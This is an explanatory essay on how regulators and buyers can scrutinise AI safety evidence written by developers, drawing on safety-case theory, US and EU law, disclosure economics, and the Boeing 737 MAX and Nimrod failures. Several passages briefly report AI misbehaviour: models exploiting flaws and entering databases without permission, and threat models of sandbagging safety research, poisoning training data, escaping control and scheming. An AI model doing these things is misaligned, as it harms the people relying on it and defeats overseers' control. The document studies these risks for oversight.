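# Judging AI safety evidence written by the developer

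## What safety evidence developers write and who has to judge it

Safety evidence for an AI system consists of the test results, arguments and reports that people use to decide whether the system is safe enough to release, buy or keep running. The company that builds the system (the developer) usually writes most of it. The person or body making that decision (the overseer) may be a regulator, a legislature, a buyer, a reviewer appointed by one of these, or the developer's own board. Overseers tend to have less time and fewer specialists than the developer, and much less access to the system.

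The problem is most acute for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that models have now exploited previously unknown software flaws that they found themselves and have got into outside databases without permission, risks that were hypothetical a year earlier. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. Better evidence would make it easier to decide when to act, but the companies have much of the expertise needed to produce it.

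### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is the most demanding document a developer can write. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Its four parts are a claim, an argument, evidence and a context.

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about over-the-counter medicines. The danger is a wrong dose.

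- **Claim.** At most one conversation in 100,000 will end with a customer reading a dangerous dose.
- **Argument.** The model writes a dangerous dose in at most one conversation in 1,000. A separate filter compares every dose with a table of approved ones and misses at most one dangerous dose in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000.
- **Evidence.** The developer ran 3,000 test conversations and found no dangerous dose. It then fed the filter 300 dangerous doses, and the filter stopped all of them. (When a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. That is where the one in 1,000 and the one in 100 come from.)
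- **Context.** Adults typing in English, this version of the model, the filter switched on. If the pharmacy adds Spanish or installs a new version, the old safety case no longer covers what it is running.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the filter's misses are independent of the model's mistakes. They may not be. The model may go wrong mostly on obscure drugs, and the table of approved doses may be unreliable for those drugs too. The filter would then let through the mistakes it was meant to catch, and the real figure could be close to one in 1,000, a hundred times worse than the claim, even if both test results were accurate.

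A specific doubt like this, which would break a step of the argument if true, is called a defeater. The main reason to write the argument out is that readers can then raise such doubts. If the developer had published only its two test results, a reader would not have seen the multiplication and could not have objected to it.

Buhl and colleagues call the claim the "objective" and the context the "scope". They require the claim to be about the outcome, that the system is safe enough. A developer that shows only that it followed a standard or used the latest testing methods hasn't yet made a safety case. The developer has to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe and argue against it.

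Buhl and colleagues also sketch a safety case for a frontier model that anyone with a free account can use. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The case rests on an "inability argument" that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a series of capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results, consultations with experts who helped to set the red lines, and a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its failures). They don't suggest that a case like this would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

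By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate of one in ten million per year from experience alone would take about thirty million incident-free years of operation. No developer can do that by testing, so the claim depends almost entirely on the argument that the red lines are in the right place and that a model below them is harmless.

### Model cards, risk reports and vendor audits

Developers publish few documents that meet this definition in full. An overseer is more likely to receive one of the other three in the table.

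| Document | What its author asserts | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | This system is safe enough for this use, for these reasons | The developer | A reviewer, then whoever decides on release, purchase or a licence |
| Model card | These tests gave these results, and the model has these limits | The developer, when it releases a model | The public, including buyers and researchers |
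| Risk report | The severe risks from our models stand at this level | The developer, at intervals | The board, outside reviewers and often the public |
| Vendor audit | The product or the company meets a stated set of criteria | An auditor whom the seller arranges or pays | Buyers and regulators |

A model card (developers call the longer ones system cards) does not have to contain an argument. A developer can fill one with accurate results without ever claiming that the model is safe, so the reader has to reason from the scores to a decision.

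A risk report comes much closer to a safety case, because the developer commits to a conclusion. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own against its intentions and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

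In a later report, Anthropic examined eight ways a model might do such damage, including quietly underperforming on safety research, poisoning future models' training data, and escaping the company's control. The report also described the company's safeguards and their limits. By August 2026 the series had grown to a 186-page document with three threat models, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that explains only one of them. An overseer could easily need a week to review that document alone.

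Vendor audits have an outside author, but their value as safety evidence depends heavily on the criteria. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the state's September 2026 legislation defined a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Because such an audit assesses compliance, an auditor could truthfully pass a developer that scrupulously follows a weak plan. A buyer who took the certificate as a finding of safety would be misreading it.

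### Where safety cases come from, and why the developer writes them

Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to demonstrate safety by showing that a design followed specific rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. Safety cases instead required the company to identify the dangers itself and argue that it had dealt with them.

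Regulators of nuclear facilities, railways, and onshore and offshore petrochemical plants adopted the method. In these industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before the operator can get a licence to build or run the facility. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for every piece of equipment it acquires.

One reason to have developers write the safety evidence is that they know the most about their systems. Most AI expertise is inside the companies, which learn about a new model before anyone else does. Buhl and colleagues add that some of what company staff know is tacit and would be hard to pass on even if the law required them to share it. A regulator writing detailed rules for these systems would have less information, and the rules might be out of date before they took effect.

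The other reason is that a safety case regime puts the burden of proof on the developer. Gaps in the evidence then count against release, whereas they would count in favour of it if the overseer had to show that the system was dangerous. This gives the developer, who can fill the gaps most easily, a motive to do so.

Buhl and colleagues list several drawbacks of this arrangement. Safety cases are long, technical and often partly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator is reading them properly. Review depends on judgement, and a poor case may sometimes get through. A regulator that never has to work out for itself what good practice looks like may come to depend on the industry for its opinions. Some engineers go further and argue that safety cases create false assurance. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost to a fire in flight in 2006 despite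 having an approved safety case. There is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. On balance, the argument for having the developer write the safety case is strong, but it is much weaker if nobody competent has to read it.

### What developers must hand over, as of December 2026

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union all require developers to write the safety evidence themselves. None has adopted the licensing step used for nuclear power and railways, and they differ in how much checking they require instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, found that US states and foreign governments still disagree about key definitions and who the rules should cover.

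California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The statute (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legal archive AGORA) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million. The statute covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

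A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website, a company-wide plan that explains how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them, applies safeguards and secures its models. It must review the plan every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A model card with the same information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. These summaries are not published and are exempt from the state's public records law.

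Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the Office of Emergency Services must review those reports. The statute creates no similar duty to review the quarterly summaries, the frameworks or the transparency reports. A large developer must state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments. Stating that they took no part would satisfy this requirement, unless the developer's own framework had promised more.

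The statute does provide for punishment after the fact. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer can therefore reduce its exposure to this fine by promising less in its framework.

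Singer and colleagues describe the California model as empowering public bodies to verify what companies tell them, though they accept that the state still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. But the law firm Akerman says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework, and the text of the statute supports Akerman's view.

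The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53's core duties since enacting them in 2025. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lists that enactment as the only source of the section containing them. The two audit laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate who may audit and leave SB 53's reporting duties unchanged. According to Xinhua, they set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and require a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out covered audits.

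**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the amendments brought it closer to the California statute. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still showed that date in late October 2026.

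From then on, large developers will owe New York much the same documents: a public framework, a public transparency report with each new model, and a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. The differences mostly favour the overseer. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and incident reports are due within 72 hours. Developers need the state's agreement to send summaries less often, and fines rise to three million dollars for repeat violations. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will receive the documents. Developers pay its running costs, and it may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, a power that could eventually matter more than anything now in the text.

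Nobody has to verify the documents in New York either. An earlier version of the bill required audits, but negotiators removed that clause after months of talks under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The state is still hiring the people who might check the documents. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. In November the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, and by then the office had opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed successor would restore the audit requirement and use state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE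 Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Kodama and Chen put the EU AI Act's threshold at 10^25 operations for models deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Act states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies, and it may receive more requests for information from the AI Office. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

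The central document is the Model Report, which a signatory sends to the AI Office. It sets out the signatory's assessment of a model's risks and the measures the signatory has taken. It is closer to a safety case than any other document in these three regimes. Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The Code is also the only one of the three that routinely requires outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The evaluators must have adequate access, information and time, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. The developer engages the evaluators, and they test only the model, not the developer's whole argument. The AI Office has its own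 powers to inspect models, but it is not required to approve a report before the model goes on sale.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 and in force from January 2027, makes Illinois the first state to mandate independent third-party safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The annual audits will check whether a developer follows its own published framework, so someone else will have to judge whether the framework is adequate.

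### Four questions for the overseer

A state official reading a quarterly summary is in much the same position as the pharmacy manager who has to approve the chatbot. Each has a document written by the party that would gain most from their approval, and in most cases no one else was required to check it.

The manager might begin by asking what is missing, perhaps an earlier round of tests that went badly or a group of customers whose questions nobody tried. The next question is whether the argument's convenient multiplication supports its conclusion, even if every number is right. A manager who can't repeat the tests also needs some other reason to trust the numbers, because the developer wrote the test questions, ran them on its own product and marked the answers. If a reviewer finds that the filter fails on obscure drugs, what happens next depends on whether anyone has the power and the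 nerve to keep the chatbot offline until the developer has fixed the filter.

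## How the author's interest weakens the evidence

A company can mislead a reader without writing anything false. The developer of the pharmacy chatbot might leave out the tests that went badly, which is selective reporting. Its engineers might be so sure of their product that they sincerely dismiss each bad result as a glitch, which is confirmation bias. Or the developer might choose to test something the chatbot was always going to do well, such as repeating the dose printed on a packet.

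One document can have all of these problems, but they need different remedies. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may deter a developer from hiding a bad result, but it probably won't apply to an engineer who believes the result was a glitch, because the statute has a good-faith exemption.

### Selective reporting in numbers

An overseer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The vertical bar below means "given that":

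P(safe | evidence) = P(safe) × P(evidence | safe) ÷ [P(safe) × P(evidence | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(evidence | unsafe)]

Suppose an overseer starts out 80 percent confident that a model is safe. A safe model has a 90 percent chance of passing any one test, and an unsafe model has a 50 percent chance. The developer reports five passes.

If the developer ran five tests and reported all of them, the calculation goes like this:

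- A safe model passes all five with probability 0.9^5 = 0.5905.
- An unsafe model passes all five with probability 0.5^5 = 0.0313.
- The probability that the model is safe is therefore (0.8 × 0.5905) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5905 + 0.2 × 0.0313) = 0.4724 ÷ 0.4787, or 98.7 percent.

Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and picked out five passes to report. It can do this whenever the model passes at least five of the ten, so that is the event whose probability matters:

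- A safe model passes at least five of ten with probability 0.9999.
- An unsafe model does so with probability 638/1,024 = 0.6230. (Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of passes and failures, 638 contain five or more passes.)
- The probability that the model is safe is (0.8 × 0.9999) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999 + 0.2 × 0.6230) = 0.7999 ÷ 0.9245, or about 86.5 percent.

A developer can truthfully report five passes whether it ran only five tests or ran ten and left out the rest. If an unsafe model has an even chance of passing each test, it will pass five in a row only about one time in 32, but it will pass at least five out of ten more often than not. With twenty tests to pick from, almost any model could produce five passes, so the overseer learns almost nothing from them.

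| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a safe model gives five passes to report | Chance that an unsafe model does | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 98.7% |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.109 | 97.0% |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.363 | 91.6% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.623 | 86.5% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 80.1% |

The 86.5 percent is an average over all the results the developer might have left out. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The probability that the model is safe would be 99.9 percent if the five missing results were also passes, and 2.4 percent if they were all failures. An overseer who saw all ten results might reach the opposite decision from one who saw only the five.

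In practice, the overseer seldom knows how many tests the developer ran. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a one in ten chance that this developer picked its five passes from ten tests, and otherwise trusts it to have run five and reported them all. The probability that the model is safe then falls from 98.7 percent to 96.5 percent, so suspicion alone has raised the chance that the model is unsafe from 1.3 percent to 3.5 percent. This suspicion also counts against a developer that really did run only five tests, so that developer has a reason to want a way to prove it.

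The calculation also treats the tests as independent, which overstates the developer's evidence because safety tests often resemble one another. Passing five near-copies of the same test is little more evidence than passing one, and one pass would raise the overseer's confidence only from 80 to 87.8 percent, even if the developer had hidden nothing.

### Reading silence as bad news

Perhaps the overseer can assume the worst about whatever is missing, without knowing what it is. The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out this idea independently. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and who may stay silent but can't lie, because the buyer can check whatever the seller discloses. If the buyer is sceptical enough, the seller ends up disclosing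 everything.

Ten developers might run the same safety test and get scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, with 10 the safest. If none of them publishes, the overseer can only assume that each has the average score, 5.5. The developers with 6 or more would do better by publishing, so they do. The overseer then knows that the rest scored between 1 and 5, and assumes that each has the new average, 3. That prompts the developers with 4 and 5 to publish, which lowers the average for the rest to 2. The developer with 3 publishes next, which lowers it to 1.5, and then the developer with 2 publishes. Only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing, and everyone can infer its score from its silence.

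This result is attractive to an overseer because it requires no inspectors and no power to demand documents. But it holds only if the overseer is willing to act when a developer withholds information. A pharmacy chain that will buy the chatbot anyway, because every rival product has an equally uninformative model card, puts no pressure on developers to disclose more. Developers must also have no legitimate reason to withhold findings, and some do have one. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish, and SB 53 allows redactions on such grounds.

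*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) identified a deeper weakness in the argument, which assumes the overseer knows that the seller has something to disclose. A developer that withholds a bad test result looks the same as one that never ran the test, and a developer that didn't run a test can't easily prove it.

Suppose ten developers who never ran the test join the original ten. Their models are no better or worse on average, so the best estimate for each is 5.5. If the developers who scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 stay silent too, the average for the fourteen silent developers is (10 × 5.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 14, or about 4.6. The developer with a 5 still does better by publishing, but those with a 4 or lower do better by staying silent. The process stops there, and readers can't tell the four developers hiding bad results from the ten who never ran the test.

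The overseer's score of 4.6 is right for the silent group as a whole, but it is far too high for the developer who scored 1 and unfair to the ten who had nothing to hide. More scepticism would make the unfairness worse. Knowing who ran the test would help. If only one developer had not run it, the silent group would shrink to that developer and those with scores of 1 and 2. If the overseer knew that all of them had run it, the original argument would work again. Doctors had the same problem with unpublished drug trials, because they couldn't ask about a trial they had never heard of.

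### The simulator result that never reached the FAA

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, presents the findings of an 18-month staff investigation into how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) came to certify the aircraft.

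Boeing let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor. If that sensor failed, Boeing expected the pilots to recognise and correct the problem, though most of them did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a flight simulator and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing staff noted the outcome in six internal reports over several years, according to CBS News, but the company never told the FAA or the airlines.

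The slow reaction in the simulator contradicted the assumption on which the safety argument depended. One such result would not have proved that the aircraft was unsafe, but if the FAA had known about it, the agency might well have asked for more trials. Scepticism about Boeing's silence would not have helped the agency, because it had no reason to think such a result existed. The committee accepted that Boeing was not required to share the result, but called its failure to do so "inexcusable" and took the episode as a strong argument for creating such a requirement.

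The FAA could have learned of the simulator result from its authorised representatives, Boeing employees whom it permits to check the company's designs on its behalf. Four of them knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another warning did not get beyond the company in 2016, when a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. Those problems turned out to be the central factors in both crashes. In a Boeing survey the same year, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

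An overseer who hopes to learn about problems from a developer's own staff should take that survey seriously. Although the representatives had expertise, access and an official duty to the regulator, they were still Boeing employees.

The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the account of the simulator test is based on Boeing's own documents, and Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about reaction times were wrong. The committee also faulted the FAA, finding that the agency had asked too few questions and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

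### Choosing a question with a favourable answer

Boeing also influenced how the FAA understood MCAS. In June 2013, employees met to discuss how to present it. The minutes record a worry that emphasising it as a "new function" could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had, and an authorised representative concurred.

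That description could do damage even if it was true. A regulator told about a new system that can take control of the plane's nose will probably ask what happens when it goes wrong, but one told about an adjustment to a familiar system may ask only whether the adjustment works. Neither Boeing nor the FAA ever classed MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

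In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal had an earlier, weaker version of MCAS in mind and learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval with the request to the FAA.

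A developer can get the same effect from tests that are too easy. In the Bayes example, suppose the developer runs five tests and reports all five, but an unsafe model would pass each of them with probability 0.88 instead of 0.5. Five passes then raise the overseer's confidence from 80 percent to only 81.7 percent. No results are missing, so to discover the problem the overseer has to ask how an unsafe model would have scored, which a table of results seldom shows.

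Safety cases for AI leave plenty of room for the author's interest to influence the argument, because their most important terms are so hard to define. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Outside reviewers reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that it did not define "severe harm". DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to set their own threshold before they could begin: more than a billion dollars in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

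They also couldn't tell what "internal deployment" covered. It might have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The two would require quite different evidence.

None of this shows that DeepMind kept its terms vague on purpose. The reviewers praised it for publishing the argument and releasing its tests, and they weren't sure whether the company had used the document to decide anything. But a vague claim still favours the developer, because if a critic describes a harm that the case does not cover, the developer can reply that the harm was out of scope. Under California's SB 53, a large developer even writes its own definition of a dangerous capability, so it can legally choose which question to answer.

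Nobody can test whether a model is "safe" in general, so somebody has to narrow the question. An overseer can at least set the definitions before the results exist, when neither side knows which definition will be convenient.

### Honest authors who already know the answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Honest people can have it, and a mild case can look like good statistics. In the Bayes example, an overseer who was 80 percent confident that the model was safe should drop to 44 percent after one failed test: (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5). An engineer who has worked on the model for a year and is 99 percent confident should drop only to 95 percent. To the engineer, the most likely explanation is that a safe model failed by bad luck or that something was wrong with the test.

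So the engineer reasonably checks the set-up and runs the test again, but nobody reruns the tests that the model passed. If the team gives every failed test one more try and reports the final result, an unsafe model's chance of passing each test rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a safe model's from 0.9 to 0.99. Five final passes would then justify 94.1 percent confidence that the model is safe, instead of 98.7 percent. The chance that the model is unsafe is more than four times what a reader of the report would calculate, even though everyone involved could sincerely believe that they had left out nothing important.

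The best-known example of authors who were sure of their conclusion in advance is the Nimrod safety case. In 2006, Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel that had escaped during refuelling reached a very hot pipe. The government commissioned an inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

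Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

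He put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That assumption led people to treat the safety case as mere paperwork.

The thirty years were weaker evidence than they seemed. By the 3/*n* rule, thirty years without a disaster would still be compatible with an average of one every ten years. The aircraft also changed during that time. The hot pipe dated from about 1969, but the manufacturer fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF flew the Nimrods much more intensively in the late 1990s and early 2000s. An author trying to show that the aircraft was dangerous would have noticed these things quickly.

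BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was among them. The ministry's project team later rated that hazard "tolerable", on a basis Haddon-Cave considered unrealistic.

The ministry had paid QinetiQ, as an independent adviser, to catch this kind of mistake. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The signature gave the ministry reason to feel reassured, whereas without an adviser it might have known that nobody had checked the work.

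The Nimrod case involved selective reporting as well as honest error. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards it had left open, and had given the impression that the job was finished. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, and apologised. But the concealment worked only because the project team and QinetiQ also expected good news. The open hazards were in the reports, which neither had read carefully.

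### Whether the safety case itself is to blame

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, thinks the format makes this kind of failure likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and elsewhere, she has objected that people who must argue for a conclusion will look for evidence that supports it. *NYTimes* (Rae and Ladkin, 2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, discusses her further point that the regulator then adopts the same outlook. A reader who follows an argument step by step tends to check the steps that are there, and thinking of a hazard that nobody mentioned takes a different frame of mind.

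Leveson's alternative is to tell companies exactly what to do. She argued in *NYTimes* (2014) that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company has to follow it and does not select what to show the regulator.

The 737 MAX does not fit that view well. American aircraft certification relies on detailed rules, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained afterwards that the aircraft had complied with them. Boeing still decided how to describe MCAS and which simulator results to mention. In 2014 Ladkin had raised a different objection, asking why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf did not suffer badly from it. That objection probably seemed stronger then, four years before the first MAX crash, than it does now, although the crashes mainly exposed pressure and silence among Boeing's representatives rather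 than confirmation bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write safety cases after development ends. That defence does not apply well to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain that safety cases for frontier models do tend to come after development. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years, not because test aircraft did not crash. In their view, too many AI safety cases rest on the developer's failure to find a problem at release.

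Haddon-Cave had more reason than most to give up on safety cases, but in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. He agreed with Leveson about the danger, and listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among a dozen faults of the military safety cases he had seen. To fix these faults, he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start from the hazards instead of assuming safety, and making them short enough for people to read. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to help write them; hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed.

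He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where more work is needed, since no system is completely safe. To follow this advice, the pharmacy chatbot's developer would open its document with the obscure drugs for which the table of doses might be wrong, then explain what it had done about them. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins proposes a writing method that is also meant to counteract confirmation bias.

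Better instructions may not be enough. Haddon-Cave noted that a public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard most of these complaints. A former railway inspector told that inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inquiry began reporting in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod. According to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the Ministry of Defence later accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

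Haddon-Cave's most drastic recommendation was that the armed forces and their regulator write risk cases themselves instead of outsourcing them to industry. The ministry could consider this because it owned the aircraft, employed the crews and had its own engineers. A pharmacy chain or a newly hired state official has nothing comparable for a frontier model. As long as the developer writes the safety case, someone else has to question it, and QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod shows the danger of relying on reviewers who do not try to refute what they read.

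## Checking a model card for what it leaves out

A model card is often the only safety evidence an overseer sees. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), nearly four years before ChatGPT. One early purpose, which Google's *Model Cards* still describes, was to show whether a model works equally well for people of different skin colours or in different regions. A reader could check that from a table of error rates. Frontier developers now use model cards to argue that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and a table of scores is much less direct evidence for that.

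The cards have also grown longer. Workroom Productions (2026), a site for software testers, counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who starts at page one could spend days on whatever the developer chose to test. It is quicker to start from the developer's conclusions and look for the evidence behind each one.

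### A reading procedure

The procedure needs no access to the model. After the first step, it deals with one claim at a time.

1. List the safety claims. Copy out every sentence in which the developer draws a conclusion about risk. Start with the conclusions that save it money or time, such as a finding that a model needs no further safeguards. A developer that calls its own model dangerous is arguing against its interest, so that claim can wait.
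2. Match each claim to a test. Write down the tests that the developer cites, and ask how a dangerous model would have scored on them. Some claims will turn out to have no test, and others will rest on a quiz about textbook biology.
3. Count the questions and the runs. If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* questions right, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80 percent, that is ten percentage points either way on 60 questions and 14 points on 33. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so check how many runs there were and whether the developer reports the average or the best.
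4. Look for the elicitation effort, meaning how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it had several. They conclude that a test can't prove that an ability is absent, though for misuse the testers need only do better than a real attacker would.
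5. Check which version took the test. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), every result comes from a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy saved shortly before release. Check too whether the developer had already trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can look like ignorance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scores 63 percent on a 60-question test of laboratory know-how, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 percent. It scores 90 percent if refusals count as correct answers.
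6. Find a human baseline. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although on one test the experts had faced a harder version.
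7. Find the pass mark and when the developer fixed it. A developer that chooses the mark after seeing the score can always pass.
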